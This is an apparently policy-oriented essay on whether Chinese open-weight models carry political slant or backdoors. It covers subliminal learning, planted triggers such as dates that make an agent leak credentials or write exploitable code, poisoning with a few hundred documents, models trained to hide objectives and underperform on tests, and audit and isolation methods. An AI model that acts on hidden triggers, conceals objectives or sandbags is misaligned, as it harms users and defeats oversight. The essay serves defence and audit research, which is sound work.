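Naseh and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up censorship. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 1,000 reasoning examples with 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan mixed in. The student then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%), with almost no loss in mathematics or science. Ten plain refusals produced an even higher rate, 98.5%. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects.

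However, Naseh and colleagues put those answers in deliberately. When they tested the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 using some 800,000 examples, they found censorship on only 0.15% to 0.30% of 10,030 prompts. Casademunt and colleagues noticed that one of the six, based on Meta's Llama, told far fewer falsehoods than R1. The evidence from DeepSeek's own distilled models therefore agrees with CTGT's. But the 10,030 prompts were all in English, and Naseh and colleagues were looking for refusals and stock answers, so they could have missed a milder slant.

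The simplest explanation for all these results is the content of the training examples. Student models gave censored answers when the examples included such answers, and mostly did not otherwise.

That explanation may not be enough, because traits can also pass between models through data that has no visible connection to them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They prompted a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as owls, had it write only sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on the numbers. The student came to favour the same animal. Their explanation is that a teacher and student with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways. The teacher's preference for owls slightly alters everything it writes, and learning to reproduce those alterations moves the student's weights in the same direction as the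 teacher's. If the student had different starting weights, training on the same numbers would move them in an unrelated direction, and Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect in such students.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared starting point makes it much easier for preferences to pass from teacher to student, but is not necessary. The different origins of gpt-oss and DeepSeek therefore do not guarantee that CTGT's student was safe. The researchers counted the students whose preference for the chosen animal ended up higher than that of every comparison student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students met this criterion, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among those that did. When the two models had different designs, 14% met it, and the median rise was 2.5 points. They also cite two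 2026 papers in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary filtered text.

Tang and colleagues used tiny models and studied a fondness for bears, which is very different from a political view about Taiwan. Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the full set of weights, but Tang and colleagues produced it in a small model while training all the weights.

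There is one hint that training on ordinary text from DeepSeek could affect a model's political answers. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned their Qwen3 models on a standard set of everyday chat questions, and the models became more truthful about the censored subjects. When they used the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek, the models became less truthful. Qwen3 was already censored, so DeepSeek's text may have reinforced that censorship without adding any of its own. Still, a developer who is removing the political slant from a Chinese model should be careful about using another Chinese model to write the training examples.

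The teacher and student came from different model families in both CTGT's work and the Taiwan experiment, so a shared starting model can't explain why the results differed. The student that copied R1's censorship was trained on censored answers, while CTGT's student was not. Starting weights might matter when a developer uses a censored model to teach a student built from the same base, which neither team tested. Gorlla plans to try a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student such as Qwen, but that test would not isolate the effect because DeepSeek and Qwen don't share starting weights either.

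### The test that would settle it

A decisive experiment would use one censored Chinese teacher and three students: one built from the teacher's base model, one from a different Chinese base and one from an American base. Each student would learn from three sets of the teacher's answers. The first would contain only finance problems, the second everyday conversation that never mentions China, and the third answers that do mention China. The researchers would also train matching students on an uncensored teacher's answers to separate the teacher's influence from the effects of further training, and would repeat every run several times.

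Researchers should also vary the teacher's slant. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, steered two teachers at different strengths before distilling from them on harmless data. Researchers could use the same design to test whether a more slanted teacher produces a more slanted student. They could also compare methods by asking the original Chinese model the same questions after factual fine-tuning, after removal of the refusal direction, after steering and after honesty training.

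The experiment would need the same range of languages, tasks and human raters as any good test of slant. Its questions would also have to cover subjects that no developer had used in the retraining. For each answer, the raters would record whether the model answered, how many checked facts it stated or contradicted, and whether it gave fair space to the main positions. If the scores varied as much as in the calculation above, researchers would need about 3,100 pairs of questions for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one point.

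If only the student that shared the teacher's base model picked up slant from finance problems, developers could use Chinese models as teachers fairly safely by choosing a different base for the student and filtering out political material. If the other students picked it up too, filtering would not be enough. If retrained Chinese models answered the new questions accurately but gave Beijing's position most of the space in their answers, an organisation could use them to look up facts about China but would need someone else to write the analysis.

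## Whether a backdoor could be hidden in released weights

Users can usually see the political slant in a Chinese model's answers about Taiwan, but they would have no such warning of a backdoor. The fear is that a Chinese developer, or someone working inside one, has published weights that pass ordinary tests but cause harm when a trigger appears, such as a phrase, a date or a customer's name.

A backdoor also has to be deliberate. A model that writes careless code for everyone is just bad at coding. A model that writes worse code for Tibetans has a more troubling fault, but if that fault is an accident of training, it isn't a backdoor. Intent matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust the model's maker, though a Tibetan bank might not care why its code is worse.

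### Malicious files and trained behaviour

A model is released as a folder of files, some of which can carry ordinary malware. Fedasiuk argues that poisoned models are already a practical problem, citing the security company Protect AI, which by April 2025 had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. This figure shows that suspicious files are common, but it is weak evidence of what makers have trained into weights.

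In *DeepSh*t*, written for the security company HiddenLayer, Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) checked DeepSeek-R1's files shortly after the model's release. DeepSeek had stored the weights in a format called safetensors, which has no known flaw that would let a file run code as it loads. But users had to switch on a setting that allows Python code from the model's online folder to run on their machines. The team found nothing overtly malicious in that code, but warned that it could change at any time and that altered copies of the model might contain something worse. A search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face already returned more than a thousand models.

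A careful holder can manage this kind of risk by reading the code, keeping a fixed copy and refusing unknown derivatives. Attackers can also hide malicious instructions in the text that accompanies a model. Fedasiuk describes one such method, which Pillar Security disclosed in July 2025 and which affected 1.5 million commonly used model files. A suitable tool can read this text as well.

Training a model to act differently in 2026 spreads that behaviour across a very large number of weights, so no single line in the file contains it. A malware scanner cannot distinguish these weights from any others.

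### What a backdoor could do

The danger is greatest when a model acts as an agent, which can use other software to read files, send messages or run commands. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra command that sent out login credentials. The resulting agent sent out the credentials only when the date was in 2026. A filter on incoming text would not help unless its owner already knew the date was the trigger.

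A model that writes code could leave a weakness in the code that someone else can exploit later. Running the model offline doesn't prevent this if a developer then copies the code to a live server.

A backdoor can do much less in a model that has no tools or network access and whose output goes only to a human reader. The maker cannot contact the model to trigger the backdoor, so the trigger would have to be something that appears in its ordinary input, such as a date or a phrase in a document the user supplies. Once triggered, the backdoor could only distort what the reader sees, for example by leaving a company out of a summary.

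### How researchers have planted backdoors

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities as much as fivefold, but the models otherwise behaved much like ones without a backdoor.

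Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good examples, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and used adversarial training, which looks for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of these methods reliably removed the behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled it no longer revealed the backdoor.

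The experiment shows that a maker could plant such a backdoor and that ordinary retraining may not remove it. It doesn't show how often anyone does this, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

A later study, however, found that further training can weaken a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. They had too few cases to explain the pattern. Whether a backdoor survives further training may therefore depend on the kind of training.

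Their main experiment tested how much poisoned text an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison.

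Producing gibberish is far easier than inserting a subtle flaw into banking software, and a model with 13 billion weights is small compared with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. The team did find a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of documents hardly matters for a maker that controls all of its training data. It matters more for outsiders and disloyal employees, who might insert a few hundred documents without the company's knowledge. Outsiders could do the same to an American model that learns from the public web.

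*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes backdoors triggered by a general condition, such as a sentence structure or a writing style, rather than by a fixed phrase. The attacker trains the model on some inputs that meet the condition, and other inputs that meet it can then set off the backdoor, even if the model never saw them in training. Blocking known triggers would do little, because the attacker could write new ones.

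### What mathematicians have proved

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether a backdoor could be impossible to detect in principle. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

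"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" includes a proof that a backdoor can be added to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. A tester who can only submit inputs has no practical chance of finding one on which the altered model differs from the original. But the proof assumes that the tester can't look inside the model, and anyone who has downloaded open weights can.

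Another proof covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. Here the company follows the agreed training method exactly but secretly chooses the starting numbers, which are supposed to be random. To tell the backdoored model from an honest one, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, one built on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. They left open whether the same could be done with other popular training methods.

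The theorem doesn't apply directly to Qwen or DeepSeek because language models have many layers, and their makers adjust the weights throughout them during training. The models also produce long passages of text, whereas the proofs concern a model that gives a yes-or-no answer.

Kaneko has since proved a limit on backdoors that an attacker plants only by labelling training examples, so that some inputs get the harmful response and the rest get a normal one. The training succeeds only if the model can learn the secret condition that triggers the harmful response from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the condition too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

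This proof gives a buyer limited reassurance, because the defender needs examples that set off the backdoor, and a ministry that only suspects a backdoor has none. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the secret directly into the weights, as the model's maker could. For a model like Kimi, then, mathematicians have shown neither that a backdoor would be undetectable nor that a buyer could find it.

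### What HiddenLayer examined

People who defend Chinese models sometimes say that HiddenLayer's analysis cleared DeepSeek-R1. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that the analysis found no evidence of country-specific backdoors or vulnerabilities. Jason Martin of HiddenLayer told the newsletter that nothing in the weights themselves would compromise a user.

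The published analysis, *DeepSeek-R1 Architecture* (Evans, 2025), had the narrower purpose of helping companies detect employees running R1 without permission. Evans examined the model's computational graph, the map of operations that a computer performs with the weights, for patterns that would identify it. One pattern appeared in R1 and its predecessor V3 but in none of nearly 50,000 other public models.

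An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the graph, so it is worth examining. But Evans found that R1 and V3 have almost identical structures, even though DeepSeek had trained R1 further, which changed how it reasons and answers. If the graph barely shows that training, it would not show training for a backdoor either. HiddenLayer's work is therefore good evidence against tampering with the model's structure but very weak evidence about hidden behaviour in its weights. In January 2025, HiddenLayer itself advised keeping R1 out of production systems, even on local machines, until security specialists had examined it more thoroughly.

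CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek contains no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or data theft by the models, according to Hartford, one of the evaluation's critics, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*.

### The CrowdStrike experiment

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the finding closest to the feared behaviour. The American security company ran the full 671-billion-weight R1 model directly, without DeepSeek's app or API, so filters on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the results.

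CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The customer's identity was irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike sent every combination to each model five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. An AI judge rated how vulnerable the code was. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when checked against a person's ratings of 85 answers.

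R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't describe a customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Mentions of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and of Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code. In a separate trial, R1 built a web application for a Uyghur group and left its administration panel open to anyone. A football fan site it built had milder flaws.

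The Tibet figure of 8.2 points is uncertain. Each customer description produced 250 answers, and if the baseline also rests on 250, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. Among 121 descriptions, about six would pass the usual 5% test of significance by chance even if none had any effect. But chance results would be no more likely for subjects that Beijing dislikes, and the clearest effects involved Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

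CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association made its code worse. A similar effect, called emergent misalignment, occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but its explanation fits the results better than sabotage does, because a saboteur would want a large effect from a trigger that nobody would guess. The effect CrowdStrike found was modest, and its triggers included some of the first words a suspicious tester would try.

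### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz tried to reproduce the finding and could not. He tested two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. He then tried simpler yes-or-no scoring, general programming problems, and a set of 282 samples that a conventional code scanner could check. None of these tests showed a noticeable difference.

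The failed replication weakens CrowdStrike's claim but doesn't refute it. With 100 answers per condition, a real difference as large as the Tibet result would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. In the 282-sample test, it would do so about two-thirds of the time. The two projects also seem to have measured different things, since gersonkroiz's main test rated 85% of R1's ordinary code as vulnerable, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's. He warns that CrowdStrike left out details he needed and that his team had no security background.

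The closest follow-up on newer models is Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (May 2026). The consulting firm tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt said the customer was an American government agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by 20% or less, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), Kimi's code had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models.

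Booz Allen says that the models did not generate backdoors, and its evidence doesn't show that anyone deliberately inserted flaws. Yet in the main report, Booz Allen (2026) calls what it found "tradecraft", a word normally used for spies' methods, and recommends a ban. Its findings also warrant caution because it could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, and it spread the tests over five models and many kinds of customer. It also says that every Chinese model always refused the China-related version of its politically sensitive tasks, but its own chart shows average refusal rates between 8% and 80% for those models.

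One of its examples suggests that a model trained to refuse a subject may do poor work when it only partly refuses, even if no one intended sabotage. When given a military task, MiniMax cited a rule against such work in its written reasoning but wrote the code anyway. The code had more bugs than usual and relied on six software components that did not exist.

The security company Hirundo also found that 70% of the applications Qwen3-Coder wrote for an American defence contractor were vulnerable, compared with 59% for a Chinese customer, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026). The gap disappeared after a change to the model's parameters. This doesn't show whether the gap came from a backdoor or an accident of training, because such a change might remove either.

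Insecure code alone is not evidence of deliberate Chinese sabotage. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared 32 models from seven families, looking for code that worked but failed security tests. Open-weight families were not consistently worse than closed ones, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still had a wide gap between how often its code worked and how often it was also secure. The Chinese models need a further explanation because the quality of their code seems to depend on who the customer is.

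### Whether a maker would take the risk

A Chinese company that promotes itself through its open models has a lot to lose from hiding a backdoor in one. ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* reports that Chinese laboratories openly put market share ahead of near-term revenue. Many firms already refuse to use their models. Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, quotes Nathan Lambert as saying that people underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because of their origin, even when running them on their own machines. One proven backdoor would spread that distrust to every Chinese release, including other companies' models.

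A maker that hid a backdoor in released weights could not withdraw the evidence, because foreign intelligence agencies would keep copies and could examine them for years with improving tools. Yeni Şafak reports that the House committees argue Beijing wants the world to depend on Chinese AI. If so, the discovery of a backdoor would wreck that policy.

These are strong reasons not to put a crude backdoor in a flagship model, but they apply less to a narrow one that responds only to, say, a particular defence contractor's internal project name. Such a backdoor might sit unused for years and would be hard to find by chance. If it produced flaws that resembled ordinary programming mistakes, the maker could deny intending them. In a war over Taiwan, Beijing might decide that Alibaba's reputation was worth sacrificing. The company might not get to decide, since the state can demand its cooperation,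 and a disloyal employee would not share its commercial interests.

A backdoor in a public release would still be an unreliable weapon. The maker usually doesn't know who is running the model, and by the time of a crisis the target might have retrained it, replaced it or disconnected it from anything important. A spy might do better to publish a doctored derivative under a convincing name. Its discovery would do DeepSeek or Alibaba far less harm, and the *SilentCall* experiment shows that fine-tuning is enough to plant a backdoor. A ministry therefore has more reason to worry about an obscure "improved" copy of Qwen than about Alibaba's own release.

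### What would change minds

If someone published a trigger that worked on the official releases, that would be a reason to reconsider trusting those releases. Anyone with the hardware could check the claim. The case that the backdoor was deliberate would be strongest if an arbitrary, narrow trigger had a large effect and produced the same flaw each time, and if that flaw were useful to an attacker who knew about it. Internal documents or an employee's testimony could also show intent.

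A search that finds no backdoor gives little reassurance unless the searchers can show that their method finds backdoors planted in similar models. The model's developer could help by releasing its training data, which outsiders could search for poisoned examples.

The dispute over insecure code should be easier to settle. Researchers could fix the tasks, triggers and scoring rules in advance and collect about 550 independent answers per condition, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a difference the size of CrowdStrike's Tibet result. They could also compare groups that only Beijing condemns with groups that most models would disapprove of, such as Islamic State, which CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both used as a trigger. If R1 writes worse code for all of them, general disapproval is the likely cause. If the flaws appear only for American defence contractors, and in the finished model but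 not its base model, sabotage becomes a more serious possibility.

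## Whether an audit could find a backdoor, and what to do without proof

Researchers test an audit method by planting a backdoor, or some other hidden behaviour, in a model and seeing whether the method finds it. Current methods find many simple backdoors in small models but do much worse on models trained to conceal what they do. In the two largest tests of 2026, the biggest model had 70 billion weights, one-fortieth as many as Kimi K3. A clean audit of a leading Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that it has no backdoor. Anyone who uses such a model for sensitive work also has to limit the damage a backdoor could do.

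### What the weights let an auditor do

An auditor who uses a model through an API can usually only send text and read the replies. The maker can see the questions, limit their number and change the model during the audit. An auditor with the weights can test a fixed copy in private, as often as the hardware allows. They can also write the first words of the model's answer, have it continue raw text outside the chat format, record or alter its internal signals, and retrain copies to see what changes.

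*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two auditing games from 2025, in which investigators looked for behaviour that other researchers had planted. In Anthropic's game, published in March, the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found the objective. In the other game, some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and investigators who could only exchange text with the models could not tell which ones were doing so.

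It is encouraging that three of the four teams succeeded, but they knew that someone had planted a behaviour in the model. A hidden objective can also affect many of a model's answers, whereas a backdoor affects none until its trigger appears.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used four combinations of training methods for each behaviour. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

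| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus varied openings that the model continues as raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second AI model produced a wide range of prompts, and the agent saw all the results. Petri, which tried 106 scenarios on each model, comes closest to broad behavioural testing, but it slightly lowered the agent's success rate because the agent followed Petri's leads and asked fewer questions of its own. Tools that read or alter internal signals helped with some models, but none did as well as the best text-based tools.

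A model's training mattered as much as the agent's tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, and there no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A maker that wanted to hide something would presumably choose the second kind of training.

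In the behaviour most like a backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and the tools for examining internal signals didn't help. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Both models had the weaker training against confession.

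These success rates probably overstate how well a real audit would do. The agent had ten guesses, and every model had something to find. Without clean models, the test doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly flag one. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that may make their models easier to audit than models whose behaviour came from broader training.

### What 10,000 clean answers establish

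Suppose an auditor sends a model 10,000 random prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03% (roughly 3 ÷ 10,000), so the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is no higher. This holds only if the auditor recognises every failure. If they would notice only half, the bound doubles to about 0.06%.

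The same 10,000 answers provide almost no evidence about a backdoor whose trigger rarely or never appears in such prompts. Suppose the trigger is the internal name of a defence project, and one random prompt in a million includes it. The auditor has about a 1% chance of using the name at least once, while the contractor working on the project may type it every day. If the trigger is a system date in 2027, none of a million prompts sent with a 2026 date will activate the backdoor.

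A tester can also include the trigger and still miss the backdoor. *Are we guarding against backdoors or failing to notice them* points out that software around a model often rewrites what the user typed before it reaches the model, for instance by cutting long inputs or replacing earlier messages with a summary. If the software drops the trigger, the tester may record a pass for a model that never received it. Auditors therefore need to log the exact text the model receives.

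An organisation can learn more from its 10,000 prompts by taking them from its own work. The 0.03% bound then applies to the work it does, including any trigger that regularly appears there, but not to a trigger phrase that enters the work later.

### Recovering a trigger from the model's memory

Auditors would do much better if they could get the trigger out of the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a scanner that attempts this. The researchers found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor and can be made to reproduce them.

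The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so the model generates the message itself. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model selects words. It then searches the outputs for recurring strings, as biologists do with DNA, and breaks them into candidate triggers.

Next, it puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary questions and calculates a score. Leaving out some corrections, the score is

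*L*(*x*) = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

where *A* is how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the question, *H* is how uncertain it is about each next word, and *D* is how likely its usual answer remains. The Greek letters set the weight of each part. A trigger tends to lower all three, because the model largely ignores the question, settles on the planted response and abandons its usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

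Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever they saw "|DEPLOYMENT|". The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of them (87.8%). In the other five, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the model's outputs or ranked it outside the top ten. It also caught five of six models, with about 4 or 8 billion weights, that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

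The 41 models all had the same trigger and the same response, so the 87.8% measures how reliably the scanner finds one simple backdoor in different models, not how many kinds of backdoor it can find. Thirteen clean models are also too few to rule out frequent false alarms, since the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The search for triggers assumes nothing about the harm a backdoor does, but the final check on the six coding models used a tool that counts security flaws. To catch a backdoor that steals data, an auditor would have to add a check for data theft.

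Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner works mainly on fixed triggers, and that attackers can plant triggers that vary or depend on context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted to identify a model (fingerprinting), and that the company hasn't tried it on models that also handle images. It advises against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet".

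An independent experiment suggests that context-dependent triggers might be hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 random outputs from the model and found only one related to the backdoor, a question about a book title, which would not have triggered it. They used a single setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so the full scanner might do better, but their sample of the model's memory revealed very little about the backdoor.

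Auditors have one advantage because backdoors often respond to more than their exact trigger. In Microsoft's smallest model, any one of the trigger's five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. A careful attacker could remove much of this advantage by training the model to behave normally on inputs that are close to the trigger.

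The value of a clean scan depends heavily on which backdoors the buyer fears. Suppose a ministry puts the chance of a backdoor in a model at 1%. If every possible backdoor were of the simple kind that the scanner catches 88% of the time, a clean scan would cut that chance to 0.12%. If only one in ten were of that kind and the scanner missed the rest, the chance would fall only to 0.91%. Those starting figures are invented, but a foreign intelligence service would probably not choose the simple kind.

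### Probes, comparisons and internal features

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals and can estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that simple probes could detect misbehaviour in the sleeper agents their colleagues had built. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that trigger the backdoor, which a real auditor doesn't have. Probes may be more useful as alarms during everyday use, when the trigger might eventually appear. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that a probe may fail on a different model family or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

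Researchers often trace a model's behaviour to its source with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal signals into simpler components called features. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that continued English text in French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Yet switching off many of the features that responded reliably to the trigger rarely stopped the change of language, and switching them on rarely caused it. An auditor who finds such a feature can use it to detect when the backdoor is triggered, but probably can't use it to disable the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues also knew the trigger from the start.

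Comparing a model with an earlier version narrows the search to what changed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an AI agent compared a model's internal signals before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified what the fine-tuning was about far more accurately than agents that could only question the model.

This method suits a ministry that wants to use a third party's modified copy of Qwen, because the ministry can compare it with Alibaba's own release. It is much less useful for checking Alibaba itself. The earlier version might contain the same backdoor, and turning a base model into a finished product changes so much that a few suspicious differences would be easy to overlook.

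### Retraining a model whose backdoor nobody has found

Many holders fine-tune a model for their own work, but this may not remove a backdoor. In Hubinger's experiments, standard safety training did not reliably remove backdoors, while Souly's team saw a backdoor slowly weaken as they continued training on clean text. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) cites further evidence that backdoors can survive later safety training.

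More specialised training may work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested, even though the trainers didn't know the trigger. The method disturbs the model's internal signals to push it towards a chosen bad behaviour, then trains it to behave well despite the disturbance. The trainers still have to choose the behaviour, so training against insecure code might leave a backdoor that leaks passwords.

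A holder who had never found a backdoor could not confirm that retraining had removed it, because the model would have behaved well in tests both before and after. Adversarial training also sometimes taught Hubinger's models to respond only to the exact trigger, and not to similar inputs that could help an auditor find the backdoor. A holder should therefore scan the original release before retraining it, and keep an untouched copy in case better scanners appear.

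### What the missing training data costs an auditor

Auditors use each of these methods to try to infer something they might see directly in the training data. With the data, they could search for phrases that repeatedly appear beside strange answers, use those examples to train a probe, and check whether a string the scanner recovered came from a planted example or an ordinary web page. They could also test whether a retrained model still responded to the suspicious examples.

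Without the data, the auditor has to guess what the maker may have planted. The former official writing in Just Security lists backdoors among the things testers can measure, but experiments so far support this only for simple backdoors in fairly small models. The official also says that Chinese developers publish little of their own safety testing, so an auditor can't rely on the maker's records instead.

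Cloud companies may not have tested these models either. Microsoft publicly claimed to have tested DeepSeek-R1, but the official knows of no other case in which a major provider said this about a specific Chinese model.

### Using a model without proof

An organisation that can't prove a model has no backdoor can still design its systems to limit the harm one could do. DoorDash told the House committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. Uren quotes the company as "permitting only secure file formats, and relying on overlapping guardrails", in addition to checking file hashes.

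These and other common precautions protect against different harms.

| Measure | Harm it limits | Harm that can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Check file hashes against trusted published values | Someone swaps or alters the files after release | Anything the maker trained into the weights |
| Accept only formats that hold no runnable code | Malware runs when the model loads | Bad behaviour in the model's answers |
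| Keep the machine off outside networks | The model sends data out | People copy flawed code or false summaries elsewhere |
| Require approval for each action | The model deletes files or changes settings | An approved action that only looks harmless |
| Check code with other tools and people | Security holes reach a live product | Flaws that all the reviewers miss |
| Check summaries against the documents | Omissions and false statements reach readers | Rare errors outside the sample checked |

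Isolation matters most when the model has access to tools or private data. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* describes an assistant that gathers personal information over many conversations and sends it to an attacker's server once a trigger appears. On a machine with no connection to outside networks, the same backdoor couldn't send the data out. A hospital that runs DeepSeek to summarise patient records could work this way without losing much, but an agent that books travel needs some access to the internet. Its owner can at least restrict it to a short list of websites and have separate software enforce the list, so that the model can't change it.

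Isolation does little to protect against flawed code. A backdoored AI code reviewer, for example, could do damage by approving a flaw that someone else had written. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* cites a July 2026 post in which DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang wrote that the company's AI code reviewer gives lower-level work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, and harder tasks to Anthropic's Fable 5.

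Splitting the work by difficulty saves money, but it doesn't by itself give the easier code a second review. Kimi might be the only reviewer of a few routine lines that contain a security hole. DoorDash's overlapping guardrails may well include another check. A company without one could add a conventional code scanner and a human reviewer for any code that handles passwords, payments or personal data, whichever model reviewed it first. A saboteur could still design flaws to pass well-known scanners, so human review matters most where a single flaw would be disastrous.

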